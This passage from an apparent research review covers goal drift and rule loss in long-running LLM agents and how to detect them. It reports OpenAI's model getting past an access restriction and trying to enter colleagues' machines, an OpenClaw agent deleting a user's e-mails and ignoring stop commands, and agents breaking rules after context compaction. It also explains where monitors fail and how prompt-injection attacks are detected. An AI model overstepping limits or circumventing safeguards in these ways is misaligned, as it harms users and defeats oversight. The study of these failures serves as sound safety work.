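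OpenAI paused access to the model, gave it further training, added a monitor that reviews whole trajectories, and then restored limited access. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low severity.

One of the missed cases resembles the migration agent's search for a missing backup. The model found that a resource it had been using was gone. It then connected to its owner's other machines and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Looking for the missing resource was sensible replanning, but the model had no good reason to try colleagues' machines. In another missed case, the model's commands kept hanging. It issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but that command also timed out.

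### Rates and incidents

OpenAI does not give the number of runs behind these incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the model got around restrictions in one run out of ten or one out of ten thousand. The experiments give rates per surprise, but the researchers decide how often surprises occur. If an agent misses 41% of wrong values, the best case Kraishan's figures suggest, and such values turn up in one run out of a thousand, it will miss one about once every 2,400 runs. If they turn up in one run out of ten, it will miss one about once every 24 runs. Operators need to know how often their own tools return wrong values before they can use the experimental rate.

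The two kinds of evidence also tend to leave out different responses. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, an agent could retry, take another route or give up, but it had no restriction to get round. Short runs also make rule-breaking less likely to appear. Kraishan stopped each run after 15 tool calls and Zhu and colleagues after 25 steps, whereas OpenAI's model took an hour to get past the restriction on outside access. The absence of rule-breaking in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that an agent would not break rules.

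Incident reports are more likely to include behaviour that someone notices. An agent that leaves the loyalty points behind triggers no alert, and the financial firm discovered its outdated identity checks only through an internal audit.

OpenAI has since turned its incidents into tests. It reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures. Repeating such a test many times would show how often a model gets around a given obstacle, but only for the kinds of obstacle that someone thought to include.

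## Why do agents lose track of goals and rules during long tasks?

An agent can lose track of its instructions even if nothing surprising happens. By the second evening of a two-day database migration, the rule against deleting anything without approval may sit above thousands of lines of server output. The rule is still in the agent's context, so we have to explain why other text outweighs it. Alternatively, the software may have replaced the whole first day with a short summary that omits the rule, so that it is no longer in the agent's context.

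### A fund manager under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in a simulated stock market. A language model managed a fund, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context) gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent saw new prices and traded shares. Some shares suited its goal and others suited a competing goal, such as maximising profit, so its trades showed which goal it was following.

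In one test, the agent read news about more successful rivals and e-mails from stakeholders who wanted higher profits, but nobody ordered it to change its goal. Once it began to drift, it also read articles praising its new strategy. In another, the agent's system prompt included an instruction to pursue profit, as a means to its main goal, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund was large enough and switch back.

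To score drift, let φ be the share of the available money that the agent invests in shares that suit its goal. Then

drift through action = φ(undisturbed run) − φ(test run)

with negative differences counted as zero. An agent that invests 80% of its money suitably when undisturbed and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measures how many unsuitable shares the agent fails to sell after a switch, again compared with an undisturbed run. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

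When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models in the study drifted under pressure, with scores of 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. Newer models have since replaced all four.

With the stronger prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to the emissions goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. In 240 runs that involved a switch, it showed no drift through action and only a little through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of pursuing profit. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score was above 0.9 under pressure when its goal was profit and the prompt was weak, so how well it kept to its goal depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

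Drift through inaction was usually larger than drift through action. An operator who checks only an agent's new actions could therefore miss old decisions that the agent should have reversed, which make up much of the drift.

### Following its own example

Drift after a switch grew with the length of the profit phase. To test whether length itself was the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced that phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions explains little of the drift.

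Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents imitate the behaviour they see in their own history, by replacing the agent's earlier messages with random text. The more random text the history contained, the higher the drift scores. But an agent that imitates random text can't use its trading tools, so it automatically gets the highest drift score. Most of the correlations with the original results were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

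Imitation would explain why, with the strong prompt, pressure alone caused little drift but a switch caused much more. An agent that repeats its earlier actions stays on its goal under pressure, but keeps pursuing the temporary goal after a switch. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, except that here the earlier actions were correct when the agent took them. Because an agent may only be repeating itself, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence that it is still consulting its goal.

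### Taking over a drifting agent's work

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the stock-market test on newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. The models' goal was to make a profit, and they were under pressure to favour the environment instead. Over 30 steps, none of them drifted from the goal beyond minor fluctuations.

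The results changed when a newer model took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. The new model saw the whole history and managed the fund for ten more steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash not only continued the drift but generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. In further tests, GPT-4o mini first went through a goal switch and ten more steps before handing over. The models that consistently returned to the assigned goal were:

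| History before the takeover | Models that recovered fully |
|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| 16-step temporary goal, then 10 steps | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| 32-step temporary goal, then 10 steps | GPT-5.1 |

The takeovers under pressure all started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so repeating them doesn't show how much the result depends on that run's history.

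Some of this drift may come from uncertainty about the task. After the 32-step phase, most models invested new money for profit but kept the environmental shares that GPT-4o mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because their prompt told the agent to use its entire budget, including shares it already held. In the pressure test, when they left that detail out of the prompt, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully either. A model that takes over from another may reasonably be unsure whether to undo its predecessor's decisions, and an operator can clarify this with one sentence of instruction.

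An agent can also follow its own history instead of new instructions. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then switched the goal in its system prompt to emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, but Claude with reasoning usually switched. An operator who edits an agent's instructions halfway through a task should check that its behaviour has changed.

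Models that put the system prompt above other instructions did not always resist drift better. The GPT models did best in a direct test of whether models follow the system prompt when a user contradicts it, and they also resisted drift best. Qwen3-235B came next in that test but was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user in the test, yet they handled the rewritten system prompt well.

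Inherited drift was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent's goal was to put insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than managing a portfolio. A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its assigned goal, even when, as here, most people would want the agent to question that goal.

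A stronger model can rescue a weaker one's work, as the expert did in the recovery runs of Lauffer and colleagues, but both models there were trying to fix the same bug. The risk is greater if the weaker model's goal has changed unnoticed. If it spent a day treating the inventory as a complete list of what to migrate, its successor receives a long transcript in which unlisted tables are ignored. A safer handover would give the successor the operator's original request and a fresh listing of both servers, with the old transcript available for reference. Menon and colleagues did not test this, though they recommend monitoring the context that agents pass to one another.

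### When a summary leaves out a rule

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches the limit, the software usually replaces the older part with a model-written summary, a step called *compaction*. The summary is meant to keep what the agent needs to continue, such as its objective, progress and next steps. It can easily leave out a rule about what not to do, because the work can continue without it.

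Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how often this leads agents to break rules. Each run starts with a rule, such as a ban on e-mailing anyone outside the company. Routine work follows, and then a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks whether the agent's final command would have the forbidden effect. Seven models each attempted nine such tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs.

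No model broke a rule when it had the full history in context, but after one compaction the models broke rules in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Each model's rate comes from only 27 runs. When the models were never given a rule, they took the action it would have forbidden in 47% of runs, so compaction undid a large part of the rule's effect.

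Agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped, in a group of runs that also included attempts to sabotage the summary. When Chen edited summaries directly, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs where the summary omitted it and in none where he put it back. It also obeyed the rule in an unsummarised history of 5,900 tokens, so the omission caused the violations here. That history is short, though, so the result doesn't rule out forgetting in much longer ones.

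The model that writes the summary need not be the one that acts on it. Chen combined three models in both roles, with 15 runs for each pair, and measured how often the agent broke a rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen's conclusion that the summariser matters is well supported, since GLM's good record disappears when another model writes its summaries. The choice of agent seems to matter too, although Chen concludes that it does not. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke rules about a third as often as DeepSeek did.

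Compaction raised violations of organisation-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break these general norms even without being told to. The migration agent might still avoid opening payment data after losing the rule about it, but nothing in its training indicates that this company wants to approve every deletion.

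Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. As he cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Longer summaries should therefore lead to fewer violations, but agents using ready-made summarisers may still break the rule. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%.

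Long tasks also involve many compactions, and a rule has to survive all of them. Violations in Chen's study rose from zero to 78% after four rounds. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.3 Codex summarised its own work on the ProgramBench benchmark, it left out at least one of three categories of prohibited behaviour in 99% of summaries and all three in 80%. These figures count omissions, not violations. On another benchmark, at the lowest compaction threshold, the same model summarised its history about every 15 to 25 steps. If it summarised every 20 steps and a rule had a 90% chance of surviving each summary, the rule would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of lasting 200 steps.

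### The deleted e-mails

The best-known case of this kind happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she tried OpenClaw, an AI assistant, on a small "toy" inbox before using it on her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It removed hundreds of e-mails anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

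Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. Her explanation is consistent with this answer, because her question repeated the instruction.

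The lost instruction cannot fully explain the agent's behavior. Screenshots that Simon Willison describes on his weblog show that Yue told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, and it carried on. The compaction could not have removed those messages because she sent them after it happened. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed one but had not yet worked that out.

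Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Compaction can therefore cause what Yue described, but the experiment can't confirm that it did so in her case.

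In one of these sessions, the summary left out the rule and also described the task as deleting promotional e-mails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions. Changes like this to the agent's goal may be why repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions only from 30 to 13.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Users can make a rule only slightly more likely to be kept when an agent's history is summarised. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that summaries kept 17% of them on average. Summaries were more likely to keep an instruction if it was marked as important, repeated or, in most cases, given late in the conversation. Summarising earlier helped more, and some summarisers kept about 90% of instructions in agent histories of 10,000 tokens. But summarising earlier also means summarising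 more often, and the experiment measured only one summary at a time.

A more reliable method is to store the rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction into a list, and attach the list to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, one of which broke an instruction, the share of acceptable answers rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to 93–96%.

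This model reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a company document. Chen's version, "constraint pinning", protects rules from any source and puts them back word for word after each compaction. It reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test with three models, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history.

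The method works only for rules that someone can state as a sentence the software can quote, and the list must be updated when the operator withdraws a rule. When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, agents broke them in 17% of runs. Yue's case suggests a simpler precaution, which is to save the rule in a file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that her instruction was only in the chat, although OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compaction. The agent wrote her rule into that file afterwards.

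### Lost intentions and misdirected ones

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) divides goal drift into two kinds. In *commitment drift*, the intention is missing from the agent's later context. In *binding drift*, the intention is present, but the agent no longer connects it to the right object. If a summary omits the rule about payment data and the migration agent opens the payment table, that is commitment drift. If the rule is still in its notes but the agent has confused two tables with similar names, that is binding drift. Restoring the text of the rule doesn't help in the second case, because the agent would still apply it to the wrong table.

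Arjmandi built an agent for the interactive games of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in which a language model can only make proposals. An ordinary program, the "Executive", keeps the record of goals and of what the agent has learned. It accepts a proposed game rule as tested only if the model's prediction, logged before an action, matches the result. It compiles a plan from this record, and each step names an action and, where relevant, a target. The part of the agent that chooses actions checks this stored plan at each step, so it doesn't have to search a long history for its commitments. Another mechanism guards against binding drift by showing each active goal together with its object at a fixed place in the prompt.

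Arjmandi switched off each mechanism in turn to separate the two kinds of drift. When the stored plan was off, the program still worked out the plan it would have used but hid it from the agent. A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target, and as a binding error if it took the planned action on the wrong target. Without the stored plan, the abandonment rate rose from 0 to 1, though the rate of 1 comes from two runs of one game. Binding errors stayed at zero.

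This contrast is weaker than it looks. The agent never saw the plan it supposedly abandoned, so it could not have forgotten it. The result shows only that the agent didn't arrive at the same plan independently. Binding drift never appeared, even with the safeguard against it turned off, because the Executive also checks which object each action affects. Arjmandi acknowledges that the agent completed no level of any game in 52 runs.

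The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Pinning a rule deals with commitment drift. For binding drift, the software could store the payment table's exact identifier with the rule and check every command against it. That would protect the table whatever the model remembered, but not card numbers in a loyalty-points table that nobody had listed.

### Training models to remember

Developers can also try to improve the model's own memory for instructions. The plan reminders tested by Liu and colleagues suggest that repeating instructions has some effect, but the model still has to give them enough weight. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It trained its long-running model to remember them better, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer.

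OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say whether the forgotten instructions were still in the model's context. If they were, training could teach the model to keep following them as the history grows. If compaction had removed them, the acting model could not recover them from its context, so training would have to improve the summaries. That is possible where the same model writes them, as GPT-5.3 Codex does.

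## How can a deviation be detected while the agent is running?

Pinned rules and better memory make deviations less likely, but an operator still needs to notice the ones that happen, preferably before the migration agent shuts down the old server. A *monitor* is a program that reads the trajectory as it grows and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It can compare the trajectory with the stated steps, the conditions that the remaining steps depend on, the rules, or the goal. When the agent finds the loyalty-points table, each comparison gives a different pattern of alarms:

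| Compared with | Agent copies the table | Agent ignores the table | Agent opens it, finds card numbers, then copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Conditions | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Rules | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Goal | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

A monitor that checks only the steps gets the first two cases the wrong way round, as the adherence scores do. A monitor that checks the plan's conditions would include "every table on the old server has a copy on the new one", which step five requires. It can detect that this is false as soon as the agent lists the tables, before the agent has responded, so the alarm reports the state of the servers, not what the agent does about it. A monitor that checks the goal has to determine whether loyalty points are customer data. It also can't establish that the agent has abandoned the table until the agent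 reaches step five, because the agent might still come back to it.

### Conditions that the rest of the plan needs

Robotics researchers worked out how to monitor conditions more than fifty years ago. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a robot that uses one program, STRIPS, to write the plan and another, PLANEX, to supervise its execution. STRIPS has a description of each action that lists what must be true beforehand and which facts the action makes true or false. It records this information in a *triangle table*, which has a column for each step and an extra column for facts about the starting situation. Reading down a step's column shows which of its effects survive the later steps. Marks show which facts a later step or the goal needs.

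From this table, PLANEX can read off a list of conditions for each point in the plan. If everything on the list is true, the rest of the plan will reach the goal, provided that each action has its usual effect. In one of the paper's examples, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. Its plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it. The lists are:

- To stop: the box is in room 1.
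- To push the box: the robot and the box are in room 2, and the door connects the two rooms.
- To start from the beginning: the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and the door connects the two rooms.

After every action, PLANEX checks the lists from the goal backwards and acts on the first one that is true. If the robot pushes and the box doesn't move, the second list is still true, so the robot pushes again. If someone else has already brought the box to room 1, the robot stops. If someone has moved the box to room 3, which has no door to room 1, no list is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan. A new chair in room 2 appears on none of the lists, so PLANEX ignores it.

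The stored plan also has placeholders where the original plan named particular objects. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot whose plan is to push a box to a window and climb on it, but which finds another box already there. PLANEX would detect that this box serves the same purpose and continue. They thought replanning after every step would take too much computation, and these checks let the robot skip or repeat steps without replanning.

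Ignoring harmless surprises is safe only if the list of conditions is complete. If the list for step five says "every table in the inventory has a copy", the loyalty points count as irrelevant, just like the chair. STRIPS derives its lists by proving that each action is possible, but a five-line plan from a language model comes with no such proof. The model could write the conditions itself, but if it didn't consider an incomplete inventory while planning, it may overlook that possibility again when it writes them.

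### Rules with three verdicts

*Runtime verification* checks a running system against a rule written in a formal language. A common choice is linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule "delete nothing until the operator approves" becomes

¬delete U approve

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts on a run that is still in progress:

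- *Violated*: no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule. This happens here if the agent deletes something before any approval.
- *Satisfied*: every continuation satisfies the rule. This happens once the operator approves and the agent has deleted nothing so far.
- *Undecided*: some continuations satisfy the rule and others don't.

The monitor gives a final verdict as soon as the steps so far determine whether the rule is satisfied or broken. But it can only check the rule as written. This rule is satisfied after a single approval, even if the agent then deletes a table the operator never mentioned. A better rule would require a separate approval for each table.

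"Eventually finish the task" can never be violated under these definitions, because the agent could always still finish at the next step. The verdict stays undecided until it does. If the requirement has a deadline, such as "finish within 200 steps", it is violated when the agent hasn't finished by step 200. For "every request eventually gets an answer", the monitor can never give a final verdict, because an open request may still get an answer and a new one may always arrive. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count by Bauer and colleagues in which 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of software specifications had this problem.

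One can also judge an unfinished run as if it were over. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version of temporal logic for finite runs, in which an agent that stops without finishing has violated the rule. But this verdict is provisional while the agent is still working.

Fischer's own monitor gives a prediction with a confidence level. It assumes that the system moves at random among a finite number of states and that the probability of every possible move is above a known minimum. If an agent keeps cycling through the same states without finishing, the monitor predicts that it never will, and its confidence grows with each cycle. If there were a way out of the loop with a probability of at least 5% on each visit to some state, the chance of missing it on 100 visits would be at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To apply this to a language-model agent, someone must decide which states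 count as the same, because the agent's history is different at every step.

### How rules perform on recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules on recorded runs. Each rule requires approval before one kind of action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data outside. Some of the runs come from AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions planted in e-mails and web pages can redirect an agent. Others come from STAC, a collection of attacks in which each tool call looks harmless but together they do damage.

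| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (1,931 runs) | 70.1% |
| STAC attacks (483 runs) | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o runs without an attack (123 runs) | 29.3% |

The false alarms occur mostly because the logs lack information the monitor needs. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the monitor treats every bank transfer as unapproved. In banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions. More specific rules, such as those about where the agent got a payee's details, separated attacks from ordinary work better when the logs contained the necessary information.

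Mistakes can also arise when software translates a log into events that the rule can refer to. An early version of the monitor treated "ack" as a sign of approval, so it mistook the names of Slack tools for approvals. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%.

In 52.4% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, a rule fired before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one tool call. In another 17.7%, a rule first fired at that call, and in the remaining 29.9% no rule fired. Software that checks each call before executing it could still have stopped the harmful call in the 17.7%, but a monitor that checks the log afterwards would have been too late.

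Some rules depend on what a text means, such as whether a message reveals payment data, and a program can only estimate that. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) uses four verdicts so that a component that can only estimate whether a rule is broken can't issue a definite refusal. A refusal need not end the task, since the agent still reached an outcome that complied with the rules in four out of five simulated episodes where the monitor refused an action.

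### Monitors that read the whole trajectory

A language model can look for deviations that nobody has written a rule for. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a monitor model reads the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It then rates how suspicious the trajectory is on a scale from 1 to 10.

The published accuracy of such monitors can be hard to interpret. *AutoRAS* (2026) tests four monitor models on whether each of nine types of failure occurred in 100 trajectories from knowledge and mathematics tests. Between 94.9% and 96.6% of the monitors' decisions matched human labels. If the errors were independent, between 27% and 38% of trajectories would have at least one wrong label. Accuracy also doesn't show how many errors were false alarms and how many were missed failures. If only 5% of the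 human labels marked a failure, a monitor that never found any would be 95% accurate.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) objects that a language model may misjudge a trajectory or apply the same criteria inconsistently. After the agent chooses an action but before the software executes it, the paper's own monitor converts the trajectory into a graph of actions and a sequence of phases, then uses fixed algorithms to look for signs of drift. Inconsistency may not be a serious problem in practice, since repeated ratings of the same trajectory varied little in the experiments on scheming, but that doesn't rule out a monitor making the same mistake every time.

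OpenAI built its trajectory monitor after incidents in which its long-running model took steps that each looked acceptable but together could lead to an outcome no one would have approved. The monitor checks the trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue.

In OpenAI's replay test, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, but the test has limits, which the company partly acknowledges. The model may not repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay, because its choices are partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A replay without an alarm may therefore mean that the monitor missed something or that nothing happened. The test also used only situations where the model had misbehaved before, so it provides little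 evidence of how often the monitor interrupts faultless work. OpenAI says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions. It reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it could have missed one.

### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used probes to detect "task drift", in which a model takes up instructions from a document it was only supposed to read. They recorded the activations after the model had read the user's request and again after it had also read the document, and the probe classified the difference.

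For each of six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best probe had an AUC of at least 0.99. This means that a randomly chosen document with a planted instruction scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 99% of the time. On a harder set of about 13,000 examples, with longer documents and several languages, one of the probes had an AUC of 0.934, which rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar examples. With the right layer, a probe also almost perfectly separated documents that told the model to answer a question from documents that merely mentioned the same question, so the probes did more than recognise questions.

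The number of false alarms depends on where the operator sets the threshold, so an AUC is not an error rate. Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that the signal was about equally strong whether or not the model went on to carry out the planted instruction. The probe therefore detects that the model has registered a foreign instruction, which may or may not be followed by a deviation. It would not help with the loyalty-points table, because a table listing contains no instructions.

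Later probes look for signs more closely related to an agent's departure from its plan. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) reports that simple probes on Llama2-7B could detect, at each step, whether the agent was on course to succeed at simulated household and science tasks. Agents that had gone off course often continued to drift, so an early warning would be valuable. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks activations throughout a model's reasoning to predict its final output, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches that output. All these methods need access to the model's activations, which a company that uses a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

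### A supervisor trained to intervene

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a supervisor model to detect and correct drift. The supervisor, based on Qwen3-8B, monitors a smaller model as it searches for answers to questions. At each step, the supervisor quickly decides whether to intervene. If so, it reasons at length and gives the agent advice.

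To train the supervisor, the researchers took states from earlier runs, tried several interventions in each, and let the agent continue to the end with and without them. The supervisor learned to prioritize states where intervening changed the result most, without anyone labelling the steps where the agent had drifted. With about one intervention per task, the agent's average score on seven sets of questions rose by 6.66 points from 42.70. The same supervisor without training added only 1.84 points.

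The supervisor is a stronger model than the agent, so some of the gain could come from its extra knowledge. But when Shen and colleagues trained the same model to write a plan beforehand or to check the answer afterwards, the gains were only about 3.2 and 2.2 points (calculated from the published scores). Intervening during the run therefore seems to help beyond what the extra knowledge adds.

In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that could step in at every handover lowered the average score by 7.14 points and increased turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. With training, it raised the score by 5.34 points. These results measure the effect of the interventions, not how accurately the supervisor detected drift. Shen and colleagues also use "goal drift" for cases such as searching the same topic again after finding the answer, which wastes time, though the agent may still be pursuing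 the right goal.

### False alarms over a long run

Suppose a monitor checks every step and raises a false alarm on 1% of faultless steps. If its errors are independent, the chance that a faultless run of 200 steps triggers at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. To keep that chance at 5%, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one step in 3,900. The errors may not be independent, however. If a misleading line stays in the agent's context, one run may trigger many false alarms while other runs trigger none. In the extreme case, the monitor would raise an alarm at every step of 1% of the runs and never in the rest. The share of faultless runs with an alarm can therefore be anywhere from 1% upwards, depending on how the errors cluster.

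Real deviations are also rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a deviation and the monitor catches all 10. If its errors are independent, it also flags about 857 of the other 990 runs, so only about one flagged run in 87 contains a deviation.

People then have to review these alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, compare this work with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% report burnout. They recommend monitoring high-risk uses more heavily and using a check that takes little computation to decide which cases need one that takes more. By doing this, Anthropic reduced the extra computation for its classifiers of model outputs from 23% to about 1%.

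A second check can also reduce false alarms if an alarm is raised only when both checks flag a step. If the second check independently clears 95% of the steps that the first wrongly flags, the false-alarm rate per step falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the share of faultless 200-step runs with an alarm falls from 87% to about 10%. But requiring both checks to flag a step can also miss more real deviations. If each check independently catches 90% of deviations, both catch 81%.

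### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can also wait for several suspicious steps before raising an alarm. Suppose a check fires on 1% of faultless steps and 50% of steps after the agent begins to drift, again independently at each step. The following table compares four rules for a 200-step run. The delay is the average number of steps from the start of the drift to the alarm.

| Alarm after | Faultless runs with an alarm | Average delay |
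|---|---|---|
| One firing | 87% | 2 steps |
| Two firings within three steps | 4% | 4.7 steps |
| Two firings in a row | 2% | 6 steps |
| Three firings in a row | 0.02% | 14 steps |

Waiting for the monitor to fire a second time before raising an alarm removes almost all the false alarms but delays detection by a few steps. A running score is a more flexible version of this. It rises after a suspicious step, falls after an ordinary one, and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) similarly estimates, during the run, whether the trajectory so far has departed from the objective the agent was given.

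The benefit is smaller if the errors are not independent. For example, a misleading line that makes the check fire at every step will satisfy all four rules. An extra firing is most useful when it is based on new evidence, such as another action or tool result.

Whether the delay is acceptable depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. The simulated fund manager drifted over many trades, so waiting six steps would have done little harm, but an agent can delete a table in one step. In the attacks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, an early warning typically came only one call before the harmful one, so a monitor that waited for a second warning would often have been too late. An operator can accumulate evidence of gradual drift and also check every irreversible action before it runs.

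### Asking the agent to declare a revision

These calculations don't help if the monitor treats sensible replanning as a deviation. One solution is to let the agent change its steps as long as it declares the change first. The migration agent would report that the old server holds a loyalty points table missing from the inventory, that it will copy this table too, and that its goal and rules stay the same. The monitor would then compare the agent's actions with the revised steps. Copying the table would no longer raise an alarm, but an undeclared departure still would. If the agent declared a change to its goal or rules, the run would pause until the operator approved the change.

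The declaration may be inaccurate, but a monitor can check some parts of it. It can use the server listing to check whether the extra table exists, and the later actions to check whether the agent copied it. It should count an approval only if it appears in the operator's own messages. The agent's stated reasons are harder to verify. Wang's poker agents almost always carried out the decision they had stated, but their decisions sometimes contradicted their own reasoning. If other agents are similar, the steps they declare will be more reliable than the reasons they give.

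An agent may accurately declare a change to its plan that isn't allowed. OpenAI's model, for example, told its user that it was getting round a security check. The monitor therefore has to compare each declared change with the goal and the rules, which may require a judgement about meaning.

Declarations also miss the agent that ignores the loyalty-points table, because it hasn't changed any steps and so has nothing to declare. To catch that agent, the software could list the old server's tables again before step five and block the shutdown until every table has a copy on the new server or the operator has confirmed that it doesn't need one.

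## Which consistency checks can be made before an agent is deployed?

Before an agent is deployed, the operator can run a copy of it on copies of the servers and look for contradictions in its behaviour, whereas a monitor can only react once the agent is working on the real servers. The operator can do this without knowing the right way to handle the loyalty-points table, which is useful because the right way is often unclear in an unexpected state.

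### Finding errors without knowing the answer

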